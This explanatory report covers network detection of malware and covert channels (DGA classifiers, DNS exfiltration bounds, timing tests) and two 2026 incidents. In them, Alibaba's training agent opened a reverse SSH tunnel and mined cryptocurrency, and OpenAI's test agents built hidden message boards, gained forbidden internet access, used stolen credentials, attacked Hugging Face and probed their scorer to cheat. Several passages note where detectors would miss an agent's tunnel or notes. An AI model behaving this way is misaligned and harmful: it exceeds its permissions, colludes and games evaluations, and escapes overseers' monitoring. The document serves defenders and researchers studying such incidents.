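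In its last step, Pleiades looks for the working control server among the names that did resolve. For each DGA, it uses the failed names to train a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of which characters tend to follow which. It then scores every name an infected machine resolved for similarity to the failed ones. If the machine resolved 1,000 names and the model wrongly flags 1%, an analyst has about ten harmless names to rule out.

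### Fifteen months at an internet provider

Antonakakis and colleagues ran Pleiades on the traffic of a large North American internet provider from November 2010 to January 2012. The provider's name servers served over two million machines a day. About 187,600 of these had at least one failed lookup, and roughly 90% of those looked up fewer than ten names that failed to resolve.

Pleiades found twelve DGAs that it had not already learned. Antonakakis and colleagues traced six to known malware families and could not connect the other six to any known malware. They inspected the clusters with a security company's analysts, but they had no captured program for the second six, so the only evidence for those is the pattern of lookups.

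Pleiades made only five false discoveries in the fifteen months. One came from Google's Chrome browser, which looked up three random names each time it started, to check whether the internet provider was redirecting failed lookups. A wireless hotspot product ran a similar test. The others were misspelled Italian and university addresses, which may have belonged to an abandoned spam campaign, and what looked like internal names leaking from a US government network. Seventeen reports, five of them wrong, are far less work to review than the thousand false alarms a day in the earlier base-rate example. Pleiades keeps the number low by requiring dozens of related failed lookups before it reports anything.

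The classifier also did very well when tested separately, with detection rates of at least 99% for four malware families and false-positive rates of 0.2% or less. However, that test used the names of popular websites as its examples of harmless traffic. In use, the classifier has to distinguish malware from typing errors and misconfigured software, which is probably harder.

Finding the control server worked well for some families and poorly for others. The table gives the share of machine-generated names that the models detected at two false-positive rates.

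| Malware family | Recognised at 1% false positives | Recognised at 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Bamital | 100% | 100% |
| Zeus.v3 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BankPatch | 93.2% | 99.9% |
| Expiro.Z | 78.2% | 91.8% |
| Shiz | 21.0% | 96.6% |
| Boonana | 15.6% | 27.7% |

The model did worst on Boonana because the malware put its random text in front of domains belonging to dynamic DNS providers, companies that let customers create addresses under their domains. The model's input therefore mixed the random text with 59 different provider domains. Free tunnel services often name their users' connections in the same way, so an agent's tunnel could be similarly hard to detect, except that there would also be no long run of failed names to train a model on.

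Pleiades also needs a large network to discover new DGAs. On the day of discovery, each DGA had on average 32 infected machines on the provider's network, or about one in 60,000. A company with 20,000 computers would usually have none, and if it had one, Pleiades would have no second machine to compare it with. Such a company could still use a model trained elsewhere to recognise a known DGA, which takes only ten failed names from a single machine.

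### Classifiers that read one name at a time

Pleiades works in daily batches, so an infected machine may reach its operator before it is detected. Woodbridge and colleagues wanted to block the connection itself, which requires classifying a name as soon as a machine queries it, without knowing which other machines have queried it. Older classifiers of this kind used hand-picked features, such as the ratio of vowels to consonants or the share of a name made up of real words. By the second measure, "facebook" scores 1 and "face1234" scores 0.5. A malware author who learns the features can design names to evade them.

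Woodbridge and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence while keeping a running state, to learn the features instead of choosing them by hand. The network turns each character into a list of 128 numbers and processes the characters in order. After each one, learned "gates" control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new input to add, so the network can detect combinations of letters several positions apart. A final layer turns the result into a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (machine-generated).

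Woodbridge and colleagues trained the network on domain names generated by 30 types of malware. It detected 90% of machine-generated names at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, which they report is one-twentieth the rate of the next best method. Scoring a name took 20 milliseconds on a laptop.

Even at that rate, most alerts can be false if each name is judged alone. Suppose a company's machines look up 1,000,000 different names a day, ten of which are machine-generated. The classifier would flag nine of them and about 100 harmless names, so 8% of its alerts would be real. The method works against botnets in large part because each infected machine looks up many generated names. If a machine running Conficker C looked up 500, the classifier would flag roughly 450, and an administrator could ignore every machine with fewer than, say, five flagged names.

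Generated names made of ordinary words are harder to detect. The malware Suppobox joins two words, typically English ones, as many real businesses do when they choose a web address. Woodbridge and colleagues call such names extremely difficult to predict without other information, although among the methods they compared that judge one name at a time, only theirs could classify them at all. They also point out that the network can be retrained for a new malware family without anyone designing new features. But retraining requires examples of the new family's names, which have to come from captured malware or a system like Pleiades.

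### Why an agent has little use for a DGA

A DGA is useful for a program that must find its operator again after losing an address but can only follow instructions written before release. Thousands of copies must also compute the same domain names independently. An AI agent that loses an address can read its notes and open an account somewhere else. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agent used single-use endpoints on public services, whose domain names already existed and resolved normally.

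Pleiades would not detect such a case, because it needs several machines to compute the same list of names in advance and many of those names to fail to resolve. A single agent reading a message store produces one successful lookup of a popular name, which a single-name classifier would also pass as harmless. If the agent registered its own domain, the name would not need to be a random string, and a language model asked for a domain name will usually produce one that sounds like a business.

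Failed lookups could still help in some situations. An agent could write a DGA into a script that it leaves behind, and the older methods would apply to that script as they do to any other malware. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network may also guess at plausible server names and generate a series of NXDOMAIN responses, although a well-behaved coding agent with a wrong package address would do the same on a smaller scale. These responses would be easiest to interpret in a test sandbox with strict egress control.

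Random-looking names also appear when a program hides data in its lookups. These names typically all end in one registered domain, whose owner runs the name server that receives them. A detector can therefore look for a large amount of text going to a single domain, even if none of the lookups fail.

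## Covert-channel analysis: bounds on name lookups and tests of packet timing

A covert channel carries data through a medium not meant for communication. A program can hide data in the text of name lookups, for example, or in the timing of packets. Research on covert channels began with computers that several customers shared, well before most companies had a network to monitor.

### Lampson's confinement problem

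A company that runs an outside firm's payroll program on its own salary records can stop the program from opening other files, but stopping it from passing the salaries back to that firm is much harder. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, named this difficulty and pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong calculation, generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

Lampson sorted leaks into three classes. The program might use storage, such as a file that its owner reads later. It might use a legitimate channel, such as the bill, whose amount could encode a few bits. Or it might use what Lampson called a covert channel, one not intended to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

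Researchers now usually count storage channels as covert too, and distinguish them from timing channels. A storage channel carries the message in content, such as the name in a lookup, while a timing channel carries it in the intervals between events. Some channels have features of both.

Lampson's full solution required a confined program to keep nothing from one run to the next, a condition that OpenAI's agents got around in 2026 by leaving notes in directory names. It also required the customer to control everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels, even if this slows the program down. For customers who could accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding approach of limiting how much a covert channel could carry.

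### An upper limit on what lookups can carry

Nearly every network has to allow name lookups through the domain name system (DNS). When a machine looks up a name, the company's name server normally forwards the query to a server run by the domain's owner, who receives any text that came before the domain in the name. The text gets through even if a firewall blocks direct contact with the owner's server. The agent in the Hugging Face intrusion reportedly used DNS to send out data.

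Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, found that searching for known tunnelling tools misses new encodings, and that searching for strange names also flags ordinary traffic, which contains many such names. On one day in 2011, machines at a US national laboratory made 35 million lookups, and in 76,523 of them at least 100 characters preceded the registered domain. Spotify, a backup program and an antivirus product all looked up long strings of apparently random characters.

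Some leaks are too small for anyone to recognise. A program that sent one bit a day would need only one ordinary-looking lookup each day. Paxson and colleagues therefore calculated the most information a machine could have sent to a domain in a day, whatever encoding it used, and investigated only if that amount exceeded their chosen limit of 4,096 bytes.

For one machine and one domain, the calculation starts with all of the day's lookups under that domain. Where the logs allow it, the software leaves out any that the company's name server answered from memory, because those never reached the domain's owner. It then separates the rest into three sequences:

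- the names
- the record types, meaning the kind of information requested
- the intervals between lookups, in units of 10 milliseconds

The software compresses each sequence with three standard compression programs and keeps the smallest result. It also tries replacing each name with a number, so that a, b, b, a, b becomes 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 plus a table of two names, which counts towards the size. The total is

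B = size(names) + size(types) + size(intervals).

The compression is lossless, so two different sequences of lookups never produce the same file. There are 256ⁿ different files of n bytes, so a sender whose lookups always compress to n bytes can choose among at most 256ⁿ messages, which is n bytes of information. The true amount may be far lower, since the compressed size also includes meaningless variation. But when Paxson and colleagues sent files of known size through four kinds of channel, their estimates were only 5% to 11% too high.

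Compressing everything would take too long, so the software first makes a rough estimate that errs on the high side. For names it is

I = C + L · log₂(D) / 8,

where L is the number of lookups, D the number of different names and C the total number of characters in those names. If a machine makes 200 lookups of ten names totalling 150 characters, I is 150 + 83, or 233 bytes. If it looks up 200 different names of 40 characters each, I is 8,191 bytes. The software makes similar estimates for types and timing, and compresses the data only if the sum reaches the limit.

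On one day at an industrial research laboratory, this process started with 45 million lookups across 65,000 domains. The name server had answered 41 million of them from its cache. The rough estimate and an earlier filter for uninteresting domains left 46, and compression cleared 34 of those. Analysts had already examined 11 of the remaining 12, leaving one to investigate.

### Fifty-nine tunnels in 230 billion lookups

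Paxson and colleagues analysed 230 billion lookups from six sources. Three of the sources resembled the networks they had designed the method for, and had logs that identified individual machines.

| Site | Days of data | Domains flagged | Confirmed tunnels | Malware | Flagged in a typical week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research laboratory | 1,212 | 362 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| National research laboratory | 2,565 | 433 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
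| Supercomputer centre | 1,642 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Only six of the 833 flagged domains, or 0.7%, were tunnels or malware. This is much lower than BAYWATCH's 19%, but the difference matters little when an analyst has only one or two domains a week to check. Most are also quick to dismiss. For example, an attacker would have to control Google's name servers to receive hidden messages sent to google.com, and that would be a far more serious problem for Google than the messages. Analysts add each domain they have checked to a list so that the software does not flag it again, but this means nobody looks at later traffic to that domain.

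Staff at the national laboratory had set up both of its tunnels to get free internet access at paid Wi-Fi hotspots. The other 57 tunnels came from a collection dominated by one large US internet provider. Paxson and colleagues raised the limit to 10 kB for this collection because the data mixed many users together. Of the 57, 42 belonged to a product for evading censorship and ten to a program offering free Wi-Fi. The remaining five used Iodine, a public tunnelling tool, for unknown reasons. The method finds real tunnels, but these results provide little evidence about tunnels built by attackers.

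Paxson and colleagues describe the procedure as free from false negatives, which is true only above the 4 kB limit and under their assumptions. A page of an agent's notes would fit within that limit. Reducing it to 256 bytes would increase the industrial laboratory's workload about fiftyfold, to roughly 100 domains a week. The limit applies separately to each machine and domain, so it does not restrict the total sent through several of them. The calculation covers lookups but not the answers, which can carry instructions back to the machine.

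### Newer detectors and encrypted lookups

Recent detectors mostly learn from examples. In *Improving DNS Exfiltration Detection via Transformer Pretraining*, Tomić, Cvetanović and Tadić (2026) trained a character-level language model on domain names that customers of a Serbian internet provider looked up in one day. They added artificial examples of data theft, generated with known tools. With its threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, the model detected 99.3% of the malicious names.

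But the machines at the national laboratory looked up 1.2 million different names in a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the model would flag about 1,200 harmless names, although many might share a domain. With the information bound, the same laboratory had about one domain a week to check. Tomić and colleagues also warn that older detectors, which work well on large transfers, become less reliable when a tunnel is slow.

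Another weakness is that earlier work almost exclusively tested academic tools and methods, as Petrov, Ruffing and colleagues (2025) observe in *Domainator*. They ran seven malware samples and tunnelling tools in an isolated laboratory and trained a classifier on patterns in successive lookups. The classifier could identify the program and roughly what the program was doing, even after slight changes to its communication. One sample, Saitama, had been used against Jordanian government officials. When idle, it sent a burst of lookups only every six to eight hours, so a 12-hour recording for beacon detection might contain just one or two bursts.

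The classifier still needs a copy of the malware to learn from. *From Graphs to Gates* (2025) lists reliability against unseen tunnelling tools among the field's open problems. The information bound is therefore better suited to detecting an agent that writes its own script, because calculating it does not require recognising the encoding.

The *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, gives more conventional advice. It recommends signatures for known tunnelling tools and, for custom ones, watching for unusually many lookups, changing patterns and names with high entropy. These clues are reasonable but can be very noisy. When Paxson and colleagues added up the length of all names sent to each domain and kept the 4 kB limit, they got 200 times as many alerts as with compression.

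All of these methods need to read the names, so they fail if a program sends encrypted lookups to an outside service. Encrypting lookups between machines and an organisation's own name server does not cause this problem, and the US government requires its civilian agencies to do so wherever the technology supports it. Rose and colleagues explain that two of the three common protocols use their own network port, which a firewall can block. The third, DNS over HTTPS, shares a port with ordinary web traffic, so the organisation has to block outside services by name or address, and can only block those it knows about.

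If a connection gets through, a detector has to rely on packet sizes and timing. *TrafficInstruct* (Li, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark for this task that describes each connection by 166 statistics and includes none of the names. The malicious examples came from three public tunnelling tools running scripted tasks on an isolated network. The harmless ones came from Chrome and Firefox visiting real websites through public name services. A classifier could therefore score well by learning to tell a laboratory network from the internet. Li and colleagues never split a session between the training and test data, but they acknowledge that different sessions can still share tools and environments.

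### Testing the intervals between packets

Paxson and colleagues included timing in their bound but did not check whether the timing looked suspicious. Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, looked for signs that someone had altered packet timing. They tested the mix of short and long gaps between packets and the order of those gaps.

To measure the mix of gap lengths, they used entropy (H), which Pleiades applies to the letters in a domain name. They calculated it from the share of gaps in each of 65,536 length ranges, chosen so that normal traffic would be spread evenly over them, which gives the highest entropy. If a channel changes the mix, some ranges become too full and others too empty, and the entropy falls.

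Entropy ignores order. If gaps alternate strictly between short and long, H is 1 bit, the same as for a series of coin tosses, although anyone who knew the last gap could predict the next. Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains once the previous gaps are known:

H(Xₘ | X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁) = H(X₁, …, Xₘ) − H(X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁).

For the alternating gaps it is zero. The trouble is that it also tends towards zero for random gaps if the sequences are long and the sample is small. Most long sequences then occur only once, so whatever came next looks perfectly predictable. Corrected conditional entropy adds a penalty for this:

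CCE(m) = CE(m) + u(m) · H(X₁),

where CE(m) is the conditional entropy estimated from the sample and u(m) is the share of sequences of length m that occur only once. Gianvecchio and Wang calculated this for different lengths and used the lowest value. They divided the gaps into only five ranges here, so that sequences would repeat often enough to count.

They tried both measures on three known timing channels, using 100 samples of 2,000 packets for each channel and for normal traffic. They also tried two older tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between two distributions, and the regularity test checks whether the variability of the gaps stays constant. The table shows the share of covert samples that each test detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

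| Test | Channel with abnormal mix and order | Channel with normal mix, abnormal order | Channel with slightly altered mix, nearly normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

Each new measure missed a channel that the other caught, so a defender would need both. Corrected conditional entropy caught the second channel because the gaps between its packets were too unpredictable. The channel scored 2.22 on average, close to the maximum of 2.32, while normal web traffic scored 1.96. In normal traffic one gap helps predict the next, and the hidden message destroyed that relationship. A beacon detector looks for the opposite sign, excessive regularity.

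The perfect scores warrant some caution. The printed entropy cut-off for the third channel is higher than the average score of normal traffic, so it would flag most normal samples instead of the intended 1%. This is probably a misprint, since the average scores for normal and covert traffic were far apart. A 1% false-positive rate is also high for everyday use, and the tests need a lot of traffic. In the remote-login sessions used for the third channel, packets were 1.26 seconds apart on average, so collecting 2,000 packets took about 42 minutes. An agent that saves a short note and disconnects would produce far too few packets to test.

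Timing can also expose relays, machines that pass an intruder's traffic along, because data leaves a relay soon after it arrives. *Tracing the Chain* (2026) tests ESPRESSO, a detector that matches incoming and outgoing connections by timing. When the traffic had heavy random delays, ESPRESSO found only 0.4% of relayed connections at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It also performed poorly when the traffic went through a DNS tunnel, which similarly disrupts timing.

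### Ordinary services used for unapproved purposes

A covert channel makes a protocol carry something its designers did not intend, whereas an agent that posts its notes to a text-sharing site is using the web normally, though without approval. Because the message is in the uploaded text, the DNS calculation would register only a lookup or two of a popular domain, and a timing test would find ordinary gaps between packets.

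This is closer to Lampson's legitimate channel, such as a bill that carries a few extra bits. His remedy was to let the customer decide what goes into the channel. A sandbox operator can do something similar by allowing downloads from a software site and refusing uploads. That is harder in an office, where employees need to upload files all day.

A company could also limit the amount of information in web requests. Paxson and colleagues describe earlier work by Borders and Prakash, who estimated how much new information was leaving the network by subtracting the fixed parts of each request and anything the machine had previously received, such as a link on a page. The company would have to decrypt any encrypted traffic first. Even then, a coding agent doing approved work sends long questions and whole files of code, so a limit low enough to catch a page of notes would flag the agent constantly.

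Approval also matters within DNS. An antivirus program that packs data into its lookups does technically much the same thing as a tunnel. To tell them apart, the analyst has to know which software the company has approved, which more accurate traffic measurements would not show.

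## Alibaba's ROME agent and the tunnel found through firewall alerts

In December 2025 a team affiliated with Alibaba published *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on building and training an AI agent called ROME. Two paragraphs in the report's section on training data describe an unplanned incident. An agent had opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, and the team also found its graphics processors mining cryptocurrency. The wider press picked up the story only in March 2026, in reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

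The team was training the agent with reinforcement learning. In each attempt, called an episode, the agent works on a task in a sandbox by running commands and reading the results. A program scores the episode, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team's sandbox manager, ROCK, can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, too many for people to watch.

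### From firewall alerts to agent logs

The first sign of a problem was a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers, which Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged early one morning. The alerts included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

Mining is fairly easy to spot on a network because most miners connect to a pool, and defenders keep lists of pool addresses. A pool is a server that splits the calculation among many machines and divides the earnings. A security guide from Alibaba Cloud describes alerts for mining programs, contact with a pool and visits to malicious domains. The ROME team does not specify which rules triggered the alerts.

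At first the team suspected a mistake in its egress controls or an outside attacker. That was reasonable, since attackers often break into cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. Palo Alto Networks describes how one such group, Rocke, works. It places its first program on a public site such as Pastebin or GitHub, gets into a server through a known software flaw and opens a command-and-control connection. It then adds a scheduled job for persistence, removes rival miners and cloud security tools, including Alibaba Cloud's, and installs its own miner.

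The timing did not fit this explanation well. The violations came and went over several training runs with no clear pattern, whereas an installed miner earns money only while it runs, so it would normally run continuously. Alibaba Cloud advises customers that seven days without mining alerts mean they have removed the malware. That would be a poor test for an agent, because if it mined only during certain tasks, a week without alerts might just mean that those tasks had not come up.

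The team then compared the alert times with its system records and training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs of those episodes, the team saw the agent start the tool calls and code that led to the traffic.

Matching times alone would have been weak evidence. Suppose a server runs 50 episodes at once and each spends half its time running code. The chance that none is running code at a given moment is 0.5⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, so every alert would coincide with some agent's activity even if an outside attacker had caused it. An investigator has to narrow the search to one episode, ideally by finding a command that contacted the flagged address. The clocks also have to be synchronized, since a 30-second error could lead the investigator to the wrong command.

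Repeated alerts also make it easier to link a type of task to the activity. If one type makes up 1% of episodes, the chance that at least one of the 50 episodes on the server is of that type is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The chance that this type would be running during each of ten separate alerts by coincidence is about 1 in 11,000. The team publishes neither the number of alerts nor the tasks involved, so readers cannot do this calculation for the real incident.

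The method also depends on logs that the agent cannot change. In one mode, ROCK sends every request from the sandbox to the model through a proxy, and each request includes the full history of the attempt. A copy of these requests stored outside the sandbox would survive even if the agent deleted its own files. The team does not say whether its logs came from this proxy.

The team does not list the tunnel among the alerts. It calls the tunnel the most striking instance of the agent's behaviour but does not say whether the firewall flagged it or somebody found it while reading the logs. The conspicuous mining traffic quite possibly led the team to a tunnel it would otherwise have missed.

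### What a reverse tunnel looks like in flow records

The agent used SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote login. Normally an administrator connects from outside to a server, which accepts logins on port 22 (a port is a numbered entry point for a type of connection). A company can stop strangers from connecting this way with a firewall rule that refuses incoming connections.

A reverse tunnel gets around that rule because the inside machine starts the connection. It opens an SSH connection to an outside machine and requests that it listen on a port. When somebody connects to that port, the outside machine sends their traffic back through the existing SSH connection, and the inside machine delivers it to a local program, such as its own login service. The person outside can then use that service as if the firewall had allowed a direct connection.

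The firewall allows this because it tracks connections. When a machine inside opens a connection, the firewall lets the replies through, since web pages couldn't load without them. The outside user's commands arrive as replies on a connection the firewall has already accepted, so the rule against incoming connections doesn't apply. *Let It Flow* describes the tunnel as a channel that can "effectively neutralize ingress filtering".

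The table gives invented but plausible flow records for four connections from a training server.

| Activity | Destination | Duration | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading a package | Software site, port 443 | 8 seconds | 0.1 MB | 40 MB |
| Uploading code over SSH | Code-hosting site, port 22 | 5 seconds | 3 MB | 0.05 MB |
| Reverse tunnel, idle | Unfamiliar address, port 22 | 11 hours | 0.1 MB | 0.1 MB |
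| Reverse tunnel, in use | Unfamiliar address, port 22 | 11 hours | 60 MB | 2 MB |

No field in these records identifies a reverse tunnel. The request to listen on a port is encrypted, so an analyst sees only a long SSH connection to an unfamiliar address. Byte counts can also help. In an ordinary outbound login, the inside machine sends short commands and receives longer output. Commands sent through a reverse tunnel usually come from outside, so the inside machine sends more than it receives, unless the intruder copies large files inwards.

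Duration is probably the better clue, though flow recorders can obscure it. Some write a record only when a connection closes, so a tunnel still in use is missing from the log. Others split a long connection into pieces that an analyst has to rejoin. Beacon detectors are little help because they look for repeated connections, and a tunnel that stays open for 11 hours is a single connection.

On an office network, a search for long connections would also turn up chat programs, remote logins and file synchronisation. A training server has far fewer reasons to keep a connection to an unknown machine open overnight, so an analyst could reasonably check every such connection. The search would still miss a tunnel that lasted two minutes.

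Allowing outbound connections only to approved hosts would stop the tunnel at its first packet. Blocking only port 22 is weaker, because an SSH server can listen on any port. A firewall that inspects the start of each connection can still recognise SSH, since both sides announce the protocol in readable text before encryption begins.

ROCK has egress controls of this kind. Its Rocklet component manages outbound access, and each sandbox can have its own network policy. The team still reports that the agent "established and used" the tunnel, so either the policy allowed the connection or something bypassed it. The team does not say which, or whether these controls were in place at the time. OpenAI also had egress failures in 2026.

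### Disputes over the agent and its motive

*Let It Flow* attributes the tunnel and the mining to "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. In AI safety, an instrumental goal is one a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the incident to "convergent instrumental goals", the theory that AI systems with very different aims would all tend to seek things like money and computing power.

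*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and claimed that the model had decided money would help it complete its task. The team's account does not support this, because it includes none of the model's reasoning and does not identify the task. It establishes only that tunnelling and mining were neither requested in the prompts nor required by the task. Commenters objected that the motive was unproven and that "instrumental" might just mean "by-product".

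One commenter also relayed a finding by someone at Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. The software classified most of the report as human-written but the account of the incident as AI-written. Others in the discussion disagreed about how reliable such software is. If the finding is correct, the incident could still have happened as described, but it would be unwise to infer much from the word "instrumental".

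It is also uncertain whether the agent was ROME. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* names ROME as the model that opened the tunnel, but the team's two paragraphs refer only to "the agent". Another commenter noticed that these paragraphs appear in the section on preparing data, before the one on training. The team had used stronger models, including Claude and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen, to produce examples for ROME to learn from, and one of these might have been responsible. But the team also writes that the behaviour arose "during iterative RL optimization", which points to a model in training and is hard to reconcile with the paragraphs' place in the data section.

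Another possible explanation is that the agent installed a malicious software package. A LessWrong commenter suggested this in reply to sfv, who had asked in *sfv's shortform* whether the model had tried to copy itself out. The commenter argued that a reverse tunnel would be almost useless to an agent already running commands inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an attacker who wanted to get in.

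Matching alerts to episodes does not rule out this objection. If the agent installed a malicious package, the traffic would still coincide with its tool calls, and the log would still contain a command that led to the traffic. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the team excluded prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads) and other manipulation. The team's own claim is narrower. It covers only what the task prompts requested, and instructions hidden in a downloaded file would not appear in those prompts.

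The objection is weaker if the log shows that the model wrote the tunnel command. The team has not published the log but probably has this evidence, since it writes that the agent "proactively" initiated the relevant steps. An agent might also have had a use for a tunnel. Developers sometimes open one so that an outside service can reach a program they are testing, and a model trained on large amounts of code may have learned to do the same.

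Axios reported that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to its questions. A commenter on the LessWrong post later quoted what they called a follow-up from Alibaba on the social network X. According to the quotation, a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server "decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner" to create a suspicious process.

If so, the agent may have been creating something to investigate rather than trying to make money. It would still be a rogue agent in the sense used here if nobody had authorised the miner, and a simulated miner would produce similar traffic at the firewall whenever it contacted a real pool. But the quoted explanation does not cover the tunnel. It is also hard to reconcile with the team's complaint that the mining had diverted graphics processors from training and raised costs, which suggests more than a brief demonstration.

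The team does not report how long the tunnel stayed open, what data passed through it, how many tunnels there were or who controlled the outside address, so the tunnel's importance as persistence infrastructure is unclear. It gave no lasting access by itself if it closed when the sandbox shut down. But if somebody at the other end had used it to install a login key on the underlying server, that key could have kept working afterward. The team mentions neither such a key nor a scheduled job like the ones Rocke installs.

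### Countermeasures

The team searched its logs for similar behaviour and sorted what it found into three categories. "Safety and security" covers harmful actions and resistance to malicious instructions, "controllability" covers staying within limits set by people, and "trustworthiness" covers honest, traceable behaviour, including not tampering with logs.

The team then built a system that adds hazards to ordinary tasks. In a code-editing task, for example, the system might nudge the agent towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The hazards can come from the prompt, malicious files or dependencies in the code, or misleading tool descriptions. The team also produced examples of agents completing such tasks safely, for use in later training.

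Axios reports that the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training. The team's account of the incident describes the training data in some detail, but it doesn't mention new firewall or egress rules or give a count of violations before and after the changes. Safer training data could make an agent less likely to choose to open a tunnel, but it would do little against a malicious package that the agent installed without recognising it as malicious. An egress rule would block the connection in either case.

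## OpenAI's agents and their message boards, April to July 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing in separate sandboxes left notes for one another on a server the company had set up for downloading software. By mid-July about 1,200 agents were using it, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Because the notes stayed inside the network, the egress rule that would have stopped the tunnel at Alibaba would not have blocked them.

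Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). For their account, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

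### Notes on a package server

The server ran Artifactory, a program that keeps copies of software packages. Agents need packages to write and test code, and OpenAI did not want the agents' sandboxes to download packages directly from the internet. Many sandboxes logged in to Artifactory with the same credentials, which also let them write files. Artifactory did not keep their activity separate, so an agent could see what other agents had fetched or written.

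OpenAI's event table dates the first file that agents wrote to the server to 20 April, but its narrative begins on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. Its sandbox had no internet access, so the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server as a by-product. OpenAI does not describe the April file or explain why the narrative omits it. That file may have been meaningless, but it shows that agents could write to the server at least 18 days before the narrative begins.

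The first message came on 12 May. An agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task, guessed that an agent in another sandbox might have it, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. The shared credentials already allowed this, so the agents did not have to break into anything.

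The message board served as a dead drop and gave the agents a memory that outlasted their sandboxes. On 26 May, agents used information from the board to make Artifactory fetch outside pages for them, which gave them internet access. OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to a company conference talk cited by Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Agents running this model could read what agents running earlier models had left on the board.

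Agents in an unrelated workload with filtered web access also built relays outside OpenAI. They found other people's Hugging Face credentials on the internet and used them on 26 May to set up a small web relay on that site. Nineteen minutes later they set up a second one through the first, using a different account. OpenAI found no evidence connecting these relays to the July attack.

### The board's removal and return

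Heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, then switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. It also stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents had internet access and a new message board.

Many of these agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent that could not solve its task the intended way tended to look for something else to try, and Artifactory was one of the few things it could reach.

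One such agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, found that it could create directories in Artifactory's package cache with only the permissions needed to install packages. It then used a directory name to ask other agents for ideas. Wijk and colleagues date this first message to about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, but OpenAI dates the first write to the new board to 16:01. The two times probably refer to different events, since the agent spent about seven hours creating test directories before it thought of using them for messages.

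The agents began their messages with "zz", apparently because their usual tool listed directories in reverse alphabetical order. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. To send a file, an agent split it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and put each piece in a directory name.

Agents also used the board to hand over work. When a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings, and the new agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents set up personal mailboxes to avoid searching the crowded main list. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages.

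A few agents left scripts in their sandboxes that would report to the board after their runs had ended, when the scoring program checked their answers. OpenAI shut down each agent when it submitted its answer, so the agent that wrote the script could not benefit, but others could learn how the scoring worked.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out more about the scorer. They had already worked out how to compute the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

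The message counts are fairly reliable, because they come from a copy of the server's cache. The account of what the agents were trying to do is less certain. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that the model often made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI also limited the review to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the first board in May.

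### Four warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice the boards before it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action in response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
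| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the load, and monitoring raised an alert | Responders found signs of administrator-level intrusion and rebuilt the server; tests resumed on 7 July |
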